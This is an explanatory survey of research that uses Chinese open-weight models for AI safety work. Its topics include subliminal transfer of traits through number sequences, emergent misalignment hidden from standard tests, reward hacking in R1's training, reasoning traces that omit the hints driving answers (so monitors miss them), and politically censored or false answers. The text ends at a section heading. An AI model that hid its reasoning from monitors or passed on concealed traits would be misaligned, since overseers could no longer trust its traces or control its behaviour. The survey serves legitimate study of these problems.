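Of the main findings here, persona vectors probably depend least on Chinese models. Qwen was one of two models in the original study, but the method has since worked without any Chinese weights. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) applied it to OLMo 3 7B and repeated the work on Apertus 8B. It used OLMo's checkpoints to show that the vectors appear early in pretraining and then stay fairly stable.

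### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that one model can pass a trait to another through unrelated data. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out any references to the trait, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the sequences. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more often. Misalignment could spread through distillation in the same way.

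The main subliminal learning experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with Qwen2.5-7B as the open-weight counterpart. By September 2026 OpenAI no longer offered the necessary fine-tuning, so van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) had to use only open-weight models when they repeated the work in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. For each trait, their teacher model produced 30,000 completions, and they kept 10,000 after filtering. They trained a control student on numbers written by the same model without the trait.

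The animal result was reproduced on Qwen2.5-7B, and the effects were larger with politicians. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored Trump, a Qwen student model named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. The effect was smaller in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral 8B. Even in Qwen, students trained on numbers from teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Testing only Qwen would therefore have made the effect look more general than it is, and it might have been missed in a study that used only Ministral.

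### Why teacher and student usually need the same starting model

The number sequences contain no message that a person could decode. In Cloud and colleagues' explanation, they work because both models began with the same weights. A simplified version of the argument shows why. Suppose both start at weights θ₀, and giving the teacher its trait changes its weights by a small amount Δ_T. Let J(x) describe how the model's output on input x responds to small changes in the weights at θ₀. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J(x)Δ_T. If the student takes one small training step, of size η, to reduce the squared difference, its own weights change by

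Δ_S ≈ η E[J(x)ᵀJ(x)] Δ_T,

where E is the average over the training inputs. Multiplying by the teacher's change gives

Δ_T · Δ_S ≈ η E[‖J(x)Δ_T‖²] ≥ 0.

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, even if every input is a list of numbers. When the student starts from different weights, its J is different too, so the expression is no longer a square and may be negative.

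*Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill instead of a preference. A Qwen3.6-35B-A3B teacher, fine-tuned to count letters with 97.6% accuracy, answered thousands of unrelated instructions. After training on those answers, a student that started from the same Qwen model counted letters better than before, though still far worse than the teacher. A student based on Nvidia's Nemotron did not improve, scoring 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control and 9.8% before training.

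Subliminal learning does not strictly require the teacher and student to share a starting point, however. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested small models from OLMo and from Pythia, a fully open family built for research. Both projects offer models that differ in only one or two respects, such as the initial weights or the order of the training data. A run counted as a transfer if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did. With identical Pythia models, 97% of runs showed a transfer, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among those runs. With different initial weights and data order, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Even between Pythia and OLMo, 14% of runs showed a transfer, far more than chance would produce.

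How the preference is transmitted may also vary between model families. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers with random ones with the same overall frequencies, which preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. According to work cited in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the preference seems to transfer between families more easily through ordinary text than through numbers.

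Transfer is still much stronger between models with a common origin, and Qwen's popularity makes a common origin likely. A developer who trains one Qwen derivative on another's outputs nearly reproduces the conditions of the original experiment, although later training may have made the two models less similar.

### The studies compared

The table covers only a selection of studies. It leaves out research on reasoning traces, much of which uses DeepSeek-R1, and research on reinforcement learning, where model families can respond differently to the same training.

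| Study | Chinese model | Other models | Main result | Role of the Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues (2025) | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | GPT-4o and others | Insecure code made GPT-4o misaligned in 20% of answers to chosen questions, 6% on pre-registered ones | Open counterpart to GPT-4o |
| Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) | Qwen2.5 models | Llama, Gemma | Narrow harmful advice caused broad misalignment in all three families | One of several |
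| Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Directions in the activations track and control traits | One of two |
| Cloud and colleagues (2025) | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 models | Traits passed through unrelated numbers | Open counterpart to GPT-4.1 |
| Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) | DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-235B and others | GPT-4o, Llama, gpt-oss | 2 of 12 open models were consistently misaligned after insecure code | Carries the result for open models |
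| *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | None | Adapter training caused broad misalignment; full fine-tuning did not | Carries the whole result |
| *Beyond Owls* (2026) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Nemotron, as student | Letter counting improved in a Qwen student, not in Nemotron (9.5% against 9.3%) | Carries the positive result |
| *Conditional misalignment* (2026) | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Misalignment hidden in standard tests appeared in programming contexts | Check on closed models |

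Evidence from non-Chinese models also supports the basic phenomena. Most of the claims that rest on Chinese models alone are narrower ones about mechanisms, training methods and remedies, for which researchers had to retrain a model repeatedly or examine its internals.

A Chinese model first used as a stand-in can later become the main evidence, as Qwen2.5-7B did when van der Weijden and colleagues repeated the subliminal learning study. Of the papers in Dong and colleagues' archive that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 34% used at least one version that the company had shut down by June 2026. For 1,348 papers, all the closed models they used from those companies had been shut down.

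## What did DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled versions make possible?

When OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it withheld the model's reasoning traces as well as its weights. Users saw only a summary of the traces, written by the model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) cites user experience, competitive advantage and a plan to monitor the traces for behavior such as manipulating the user. OpenAI thought this monitoring would work only if it didn't train the traces to comply with its policies, and it didn't want to show users traces without that training. Outside researchers could test o1's answers but couldn't study how it reached them.

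DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with visible reasoning traces and downloadable weights. It used the permissive MIT licence and also allowed people to train other models on text from its online service. Casper and colleagues cite R1 as a release that let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the most capable ones. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which appeared the same month, explains how the company trained the model. In September, *Nature* published a version by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

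### R1-Zero and group-relative rewards

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model of DeepSeek-V3, without the usual fine-tuning on examples. The training used problems with checkable answers, and DeepSeek prompted the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer. A program gave separate rewards for a correct answer and the right format, but nothing judged the reasoning itself. Guo and colleagues avoided using a neural network to score the answers because models in training tend to exploit such a scorer's mistakes, which is called reward hacking.

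The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several answers to the same question. If answer i gets reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the answers in the group. Suppose the model writes four answers in the right format and only the first is correct. The rewards for accuracy are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct answer's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The format reward adds the same amount to all four, so it makes no difference here. If three answers were correct, each would have an advantage of only 0.58, and the wrong one would have −1.73. If all four were correct, or all wrong, the model would have nothing to learn from the comparison.

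Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Let ρᵢ be the new probability of answer i divided by its probability when the model wrote it. GRPO maximises the average over the group of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD,

where clip keeps ρᵢ within the given range, D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for moving. With ε = 0.2, for example, the first part of the correct answer's score would stop growing at 1.2 × 1.73 ≈ 2.08, which discourages a large change on the strength of one lucky answer. DeepSeek used a much looser ε of 10 in R1's first round of reinforcement learning. PPO, an older algorithm, usually needs a second model of similar size to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's mean instead, which saves memory and computing time.

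At each training step, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. After 10,400 steps, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also became longer. According to the supplement to the Nature paper, the count of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent at first and spiked after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues present this as a strategy the model developed without being taught it. But they doubled the maximum length of an answer at about step 8,200, which may explain part of the spike.

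The base model, V3, had also been trained on worked reasoning, since its pretraining data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. As a check, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1 came out. The trained model scored 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve reasoning in a model that was not trained on o1's outputs, although this small model remained far behind R1-Zero.

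### How R1 differs from R1-Zero

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek made R1 in several stages to fix this and improve its answers to ordinary requests. The table shows the scores after each stage. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses another model to judge answers to general requests.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on V3's base model | 77.9% | 24.7% |
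| R1 Dev1 | Base model fine-tuned on thousands of readable traces | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| R1 Dev2 | Dev1 plus reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| R1 Dev3 | Base model fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | Dev3 plus reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8% | 87.6% |

DeepSeek made the readable traces for Dev1 from R1-Zero's output. Human annotators rewrote some traces in a more conversational style, and a language model then rewrote more in the same style. For Dev2, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language. It then used Dev2 to generate about 600,000 reasoning samples, keeping only those with correct answers and discarding traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. About 200,000 more samples covered subjects such as writing and translation.

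This history affects what researchers can conclude from R1's traces. R1 writes "I" more often than R1-Zero because DeepSeek thought users would prefer it. DeepSeek warns in the supplement that the vivid style mostly reflects the company's design choices and could make users trust the model too much. A line such as "Wait, I made a mistake" is therefore weak evidence about how the model works unless an experiment shows that the line affects what follows.

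DeepSeek also trained R1's traces in a way OpenAI had said it would avoid. In the last stage of training, the reward for helpfulness depended only on the final answer, but the reward for harmlessness also depended on the trace. A model trained this way may learn to leave objectionable thoughts out of its trace while still acting on them. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without a harmlessness reward, so it is better for studying traces that nobody has trained to look harmless. R1-Zero's weights are also public, but the model is as large as R1.

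DeepSeek puts the cost of training R1-Zero and R1 at $294,000, assuming $2 per processor-hour. This excludes the much more expensive pretraining of V3. By September 2025, other groups were using the same methods to improve existing models and trying to extend the methods beyond mathematics and programming (Gibney, 2025, *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*).

### The six distilled models

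R1 is too large for most university groups to run. DeepSeek's sample instructions are for 16 Nvidia H800 processors. The company therefore fine-tuned six smaller models on the same 804,745 samples it had used for Dev3. About 395,000 of these covered mathematics and 211,000 covered programming.

| Distilled model | Starting model | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9% |
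| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0% |

Even the smallest model beat GPT-4o's score of 9.3% on this test. The 14B model, at about 28 gigabytes, fits on one large graphics processor. Researchers could also get most of the starting models, so they could compare a model's internals before and after it learned to write long traces. DeepSeek used the same samples for Qwen and Llama, so researchers can check whether a result holds in both families, though the match is imperfect because the two smallest Qwen models started from versions specialised in mathematics.

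DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning to train the distilled models. It also trained Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps, to test whether distillation worked better at that size. That version scored 47.0% on the AIME, far below the distilled model's 72.6%.

### Do traces mention what influenced the answer?

If a model's trace leaves out something that affected its answer, a person monitoring the trace may miss it. Researchers often test for such omissions by asking a question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favors one option. When the model changes its answer to match the hint, they check whether the trace mentions the hint.

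Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test on R1 and Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). R1 acknowledged the hint in 39% of the cases where it used one. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test and got 74.8%, but it used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement for the model that judged the traces. It also accessed R1 through OpenRouter, where the model might have changed since Anthropic's test. A group that ran its own copy of the original weights could rule out such a change.

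The two figures differ by almost 36 percentage points, so neither is a stable property of R1. Even at the higher figure, about a quarter of the answers influenced by the hint came with no mention of it. A monitor that relied on the trace would have missed these cases.

R1 may still be more informative than a model that doesn't reason at length. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often than other models, across several types of cue and after allowing for false positives. The paper suggests that rewards based on fixed rules encourage this. R1's training doesn't show whether that is right, because DeepSeek also had people and models rewrite the early traces. The trace and the final answer may also differ in which influences they mention, which is the subject of *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026).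 Researchers can compare the two only if they can see the full trace.

### Which sentences steer the answer?

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) analyzed traces sentence by sentence to find out which parts matter, whereas the hint test treats a trace as a single piece of text. Their main experiments used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They collected one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, and the 20 traces averaged 144 sentences.

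For each sentence S, the group had the model continue the trace 100 times with S in place and 100 times from the point just before it. They kept only the replacements that differed enough in meaning from S, and defined the sentence's importance as

D_KL[p(answer | S replaced) ‖ p(answer | S kept)].

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are the same. So a sentence is important if replacing it would change the likely final answers.

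Sentences in which the model planned or expressed doubt, including those where it backtracked, were more important than calculations or recalled facts. An older method, which cuts the trace off at each sentence and forces the model to answer immediately, makes calculations look most important. Bogdan and colleagues argue that this method doesn't account for earlier sentences that make a calculation almost inevitable.

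In one problem, the model had to work out how many binary digits are needed for the base-16 number 66666. It first calculated 20, from five digits of four bits each. In sentence 13 it proposed converting the number to decimal instead, and its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. It did not explain why 20 was wrong until sentence 66, where it stated that the leading zero doesn't count.

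This first method needs only the traces and a way to continue them from any point. With the weights, the group could also examine the model's attention heads. Some heads concentrated on a few earlier sentences, often ones that made plans or expressed doubt. The concentration was stronger in the distilled model than in the Qwen model it came from, and disabling these heads reduced accuracy more than disabling other heads chosen at random. But the correlation between the attention a sentence got from these heads and its effect on later sentences was only 0.22. The group acknowledges that a sentence's position in the trace affects the attention measure.

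The method takes a lot of compute. Testing every sentence of an average trace would take more than 14,000 continuations, which is a good reason to use a 14B model instead of R1.

### Steering, probes and R1's own internals

Other researchers looked for the internal causes of particular behaviours. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), Constantin Venhoff, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues studied backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. They found directions in the activations of the R1-Distill models that corresponded to backtracking and expressions of uncertainty. Steering a model along one of these directions made the behaviour more or less common.

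*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) traced backtracking in a reasoning model to the base model it was fine-tuned from. A direction calculated from the base model's activations caused the reasoning model to backtrack. When the researchers translated this direction directly into vocabulary, it had little connection to words like "wait", so it wasn't simply making those words more likely. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have repurposed something the base model had already learned.

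A model's activations can also contain information that its trace doesn't use. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) trained probes, small classifiers that take activations as input, to predict whether an intermediate answer was correct. The predictions were good enough to stop the model early and save a significant number of tokens. Without early stopping, the model often kept checking an answer that was already right, so the length of a trace is a poor guide to how uncertain the model is.

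The interpretability company Goodfire studied the full R1, mainly with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into a small number of active features, many of which correspond to concepts people can recognise. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) describes two autoencoders for R1, one trained on general reasoning and the other on mathematics. Goodfire published both, along with databases of the text that activated each feature most strongly, so that people who couldn't run R1 could still study the features. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to look for features involved in reasoning, in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*.

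Goodfire found two unexpected effects when steering R1. It usually steers a model from the first token of the response, but with R1 this worked only after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English traces began with "Okay,". Goodfire suspects that the phrase was so common in training that R1 treats it as part of the prompt. Turning some features up too far also made R1 return to its normal behaviour before its output broke down. Goodfire hadn't seen either effect in non-reasoning models, but it had not yet studied the effects systematically. The first seems to come from R1's training data, so a reasoning model trained on different data might not show it.

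### Do results from distilled models apply to other reasoning models?

Most groups studied the distilled models because they could afford to run them. The main objection to this is that these models learned to copy another model's reasoning and were never rewarded for reasoning that worked. A distilled model might write "Wait, let me check" because its training examples contained it, while a model trained by reinforcement learning writes it because checking leads to more correct answers.

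Bogdan and colleagues' results are some evidence against this. Replacing sentences in a distilled model's trace changed its answers, so the sentences influenced those answers, whatever their origin. The distilled models also differ less from R1 than they seem to, because R1 was fine-tuned on the same 800,000 samples. R1 then went through 1,700 further steps of reinforcement learning, which the distilled models did not. Of the models DeepSeek released, only R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning without first imitating long traces.

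A direct test would apply reinforcement learning and distillation separately to the same base model and compare the results. DeepSeek did this with Qwen2.5-32B, but it compared only test scores and didn't release the version trained by reinforcement learning. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) used R1's recipe to train a model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. They found that disabling as few as three attention heads could stop the model from checking its answers. They also found similar components in their base model and in a general DeepSeek-R1 model, so the mechanism for checking answers doesn't seem to depend on one kind of training. However, Countdown is a narrow task, and their model always wrote highly structured traces.

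*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) presents a method for making such comparisons in more detail. The method approximates how fine-tuning changed a model's MLP layers, which process each token separately, using a small number of features that researchers can examine. It would suit OLMo 3, which has Think and RL-Zero versions.

The objection is stronger for research on monitoring. Before training the distilled models, DeepSeek removed reasoning traces that mixed languages, were hard to read, or did not reach a correct answer. A monitor that works on these models has therefore been tested on unusually tidy reasoning. R1-Zero, which was trained only by reinforcement learning, produced messier traces, and longer training might make traces even harder to follow. Results from R1-Zero or another model trained mainly by reinforcement learning would be more convincing. R1's political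 censorship and weak refusals matter less because many monitoring experiments use mathematics problems.

### What researchers use in 2026

No single model has taken R1's place. *Lie to Me* still used it in March 2026, partly to repeat an earlier result. Schreiber and Goldstein used the newer DeepSeek-V3.1 for their experiments on emergent misalignment, and Goodfire has switched to Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with about a trillion weights from Moonshot AI.

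Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how much equipment this takes. To train a sparse autoencoder, the company collected activations for three billion tokens from one layer of the model. At the speed it achieved, this would take ten machines with eight processors each about six hours, and the compressed data filled about 33 terabytes. Few universities could do the same without outside help. With the trained autoencoder, Goodfire could turn features up or down while the model was partway through a trace.

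For work on a single processor, researchers can now use Qwen3 and its successors, which write their own reasoning traces, or OpenAI's gpt-oss, an American alternative. Donnelly and colleagues, for example, used Qwen3.5-27B to study whether a model recognises when it is being tested. But switching to Qwen doesn't remove the objection about imitation, because Alibaba also made most of the smaller Qwen3 models by distilling larger ones.

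## How does political censorship in the weights affect findings?

Chinese developers train their models to avoid or distort certain political subjects, and this behaviour remains in the weights they release. It can skew the results of studies that measure whether a model refuses requests, gives truthful answers or conceals information it has. It probably makes little difference to most research on mathematics or the basic workings of a network.

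### The Chinese content rules

China regulates public AI services, not downloadable weights as such. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to anyone who offers AI-generated content to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and avoid content that, for example, incites separatism or harms the nation's image. If they find illegal content, they must stop it and correct the problem, for instance by training the model further. The rules exempt companies and universities that develop AI without offering it to the mainland public. But Alibaba and DeepSeek run chatbots in China, and the weights they publish are presumably much the same as the ones their chatbots use.

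A technical standard turns these general duties into tests. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the first version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), about eleven months before DeepSeek released R1. Its successor, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it.

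The current standard lists 31 kinds of risk. Eight concern socialist values, and the rest cover matters such as discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions on these risks, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a random sample must contain none of the 31 risks. Developers also need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, of which it must refuse at least 95%, and at least 500 that it should answer, of which it may refuse no more than 5%. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and national heroes.

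The 90% requirement applies to text that comes straight from the model, so a company can't meet it just by filtering a chatbot's answers. A model that declined every question about Chinese politics would exceed the limit on unnecessary refusals. A scripted answer that repeats the official position would satisfy both requirements, which may help explain why R1 gives such answers far more often than it refuses.

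Companies also use filters. The standard requires them to use keyword lists or classifiers to check what users type, and some chatbots also block answers the model has already started writing. These filters are separate programs that don't come with the weights, so a researcher who runs a downloaded copy sees only the trained behaviour. Someone who uses the company's website sees the effects of both training and filters, and can't easily tell them apart.

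### What censored answers look like

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied the trained behaviour in *R1dacted*. They drew 96 subjects from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet and collected questions about them from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They discarded any question that one of three American models flagged as unsafe, then kept only the 10,030 that R1 censored.

R1 refused outright in only 2.7% of these cases. In the other 97.3%, it gave a scripted, positive answer about China. When the group asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, R1 replied that Taiwan had always been part of China and that reunification would surely come. Both the refusals and the scripted answers came with an empty reasoning trace.

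The group chose the prompts in the collection because they were censored, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often R1 censors political questions. To measure that, the group generated 30 new questions on each of the 96 subjects. R1 censored every question on 66 subjects, and two-thirds of the questions on the Great Leap Forward, the least censored subject.

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of questions about Taiwan, calls refusals "hard" censorship and evasive answers "soft" censorship. A program can easily count refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot answer". But it would record R1's statement about Taiwan as a normal answer, so Naseh and colleagues had another language model classify the responses.

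Omissions and falsehoods are harder to measure because the researcher needs to know what a full and accurate answer would contain. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, compiled more than 1,500 facts for 90 questions and checked whether each of the model's answers mentioned, left out or contradicted each fact. When they asked Qwen3-32B how Chinese policies had affected Uyghur traditions in Xinjiang, the model said the government had always protected those traditions.

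The slant can extend to subjects outside China. Underreported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* describes an Estonian test in which DeepSeek was asked about the atrocities in the Ukrainian town of Bucha. The model answered vaguely and added, without prompting, that China had consistently supported peace. Testing a model only with prompts about Tiananmen Square and Taiwan would not reveal this slant.

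Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, developed a way to find censored subjects without a prepared list. They used prefilling, which means they wrote the beginning of the model's response, such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes", and let the model continue. Their software removed duplicates from the resulting list and had the model write six requests about each new subject. If the model refused at least half the time, the software marked the subject as forbidden and used it to look for more.

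The group first tried prefilling on Tülu 3 8B, whose safety training data are public. Prefilling found 83% of the 36 subjects that the model had learned to refuse, compared with 77% for asking directly. It helped much more on R1-Distill-Llama-70B, where asking directly revealed none of the subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, while prefilling revealed many, including protests, human rights and the Chinese political system.

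An empty reasoning trace is the easiest sign of censorship to detect, but an imperfect one. Rager and colleagues examined 300 responses from the same model, half of them refusals, and found an empty trace in 96% of the refusals. But about 40% of the responses with an empty trace were not refusals. Some were short answers to harmless questions, and others were longer statements of the Party's position. When the group forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three, which suggests that skipping the trace is not enough to cause a refusal in most cases.

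### Do R1's distilled models have it too?

The distilled models matter more to most researchers than R1 itself, and the evidence on them conflicts. *Steering the CensorShip* (Cyberey and Evans, 2025) tested three of the Qwen versions on 1,455 political prompts and 513 harmful ones. Naseh and colleagues tested the same models on their 10,030 prompts.

| Distilled model | Political prompts refused (Cyberey and Evans) | Harmful prompts refused (Cyberey and Evans) | Political prompts with empty trace (Cyberey and Evans) | Political prompts censored (Naseh and colleagues) |
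|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 25.0% | 6.6% | 59.8% | 0.26% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 32.4% | 23.0% | 75.3% | 0.29% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 43.6% | 25.7% | 74.8% | 0.30% |

The choice of prompts probably accounts for some of the gap. Cyberey and Evans used a public set of prompts about the Chinese Communist Party. Naseh and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of a similar set, because many of the requests were harmful as well as political. Cyberey and Evans also used prompts chosen because an older Qwen model had refused them, so their results may partly reflect Qwen's training. But harmful content can't explain the empty traces, because the models skipped their reasoning on at most 5% of the harmful prompts.

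Formatting is a more likely explanation for the traces. Cyberey and Evans ended each prompt with the marker that opens the reasoning trace. The model skipped its reasoning if the next token it produced was a blank line, and reasoned as usual if that token was a single line break. DeepSeek advises users to add the single line break to the prompt to make the model reason. If Naseh and colleagues' prompts included it, the line break would have suppressed much of the censorship before the test began. Studies that use these models should therefore report the exact prompt format.

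Training on a censored model's answers can transfer the censorship. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 reasoning examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the combined set. The model then gave censored answers to 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan. It also censored more answers on other political subjects and more often skipped its reasoning on scientific questions. Its mathematics and science scores barely fell.

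*Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the AI company CTGT got the opposite result when it trained a model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. CTGT compared 152 pairs of questions, each with one about China and a similar one about another country. According to CTGT's account, *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, the new model kept the behaviour of the American model it started from, OpenAI's gpt-oss. The two results are compatible because Naseh and colleagues put censored answers into the training data, while CTGT was building a model for financial reasoning. CTGT's teacher and student also started from different weights, which makes subliminal transfer much less likely. CTGT tested only one pair of models, so removing political prompts from distillation data is still a sensible precaution.

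### Differences between models and languages

DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model with R1, censored only 13.4% of the prompts in the R1 collection. Most of R1's censorship on these prompts must therefore come from post-training. Results from one model do not reliably apply to another, even one from the same developer.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the standards agency NIST that tests AI models, measures how often models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's claims. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Party narratives as American models did. The test used 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security,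 Censorship and Cost Concerns*. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* puts the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 at 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

CAISI later tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking with more questions, so the scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model agreed with about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. R1-0528, an updated version of R1, was about as censored in Chinese as Kimi K2 Thinking.

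These scores count claims that a model repeats, so they may miss refusals and omissions. CAISI also isn't neutral. Its announcement of the DeepSeek results quoted the US commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Still, researchers with no government role have also found more censorship in Chinese models, and have found that R1's answers are more censored in Chinese than in Korean or Farsi.

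*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) provides the best comparison for separating politics from other causes of refusal. It tested ten models from the United States, China and the open-weight community with requests that differed only in the country involved. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the request concerned China. They were also more likely to refuse requests that could mobilise people, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. When the conversation was in Chinese, the models often deflected instead of refusing. A study that counted only refusals could therefore wrongly conclude that a model was less censored in Chinese.

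### When censorship is a confound

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a model refuses harmful requests, but 10% of the test prompts are politically sensitive. The model refuses 80% of those and 30% of the rest. If q is the share of political prompts, p the refusal rate for them and r the rate for all others, the measured rate is

R = qp + (1 − q)r = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35.

The measured refusal rate is 35%, but the rate for the requests the researcher meant to study is 30%. If fine-tuning lowers the refusal rate for political requests to 30% and changes nothing else, the measured rate also falls to 30%, and the researcher might report that fine-tuning weakened the model's safeguards.

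The test can also understate refusals. If the model gave scripted answers to most political prompts and refused only 2.7% of them, as R1 did in Naseh and colleagues' collection, counting refusals would give a rate of about 27%. In practice the error will often be smaller. With Cyberey and Evans's rates for the 32B distilled model, a test with 10% political prompts would overstate refusals by less than two percentage points. How firmly these models refuse harmful requests is a separate and usually larger problem for safety experiments.

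Censorship is a more serious problem in studies of honesty and hidden knowledge, because a wrong answer could come from ignorance or from training to conceal the truth. Over ten ordinary attempts at each question, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking revealed only 26% of the facts Casademunt and colleagues tested. After fine-tuning on examples of honesty unrelated to China, it revealed 73%, so the first result greatly understated what the model knew. Similarly, a lie detector trained on a censored model's answers could be inaccurate if the researcher labelled scripted statements as sincere.

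Persuasion researchers might have a model write arguments for both sides of an issue and compare their effects on readers. If the issue is Taiwan, a weak argument for one side may reflect political training rather than a lack of persuasive ability. The results on mobilisation in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* suggest that this training could affect even harmless requests, such as writing a petition or a call to join a march.

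### Where it probably makes no difference

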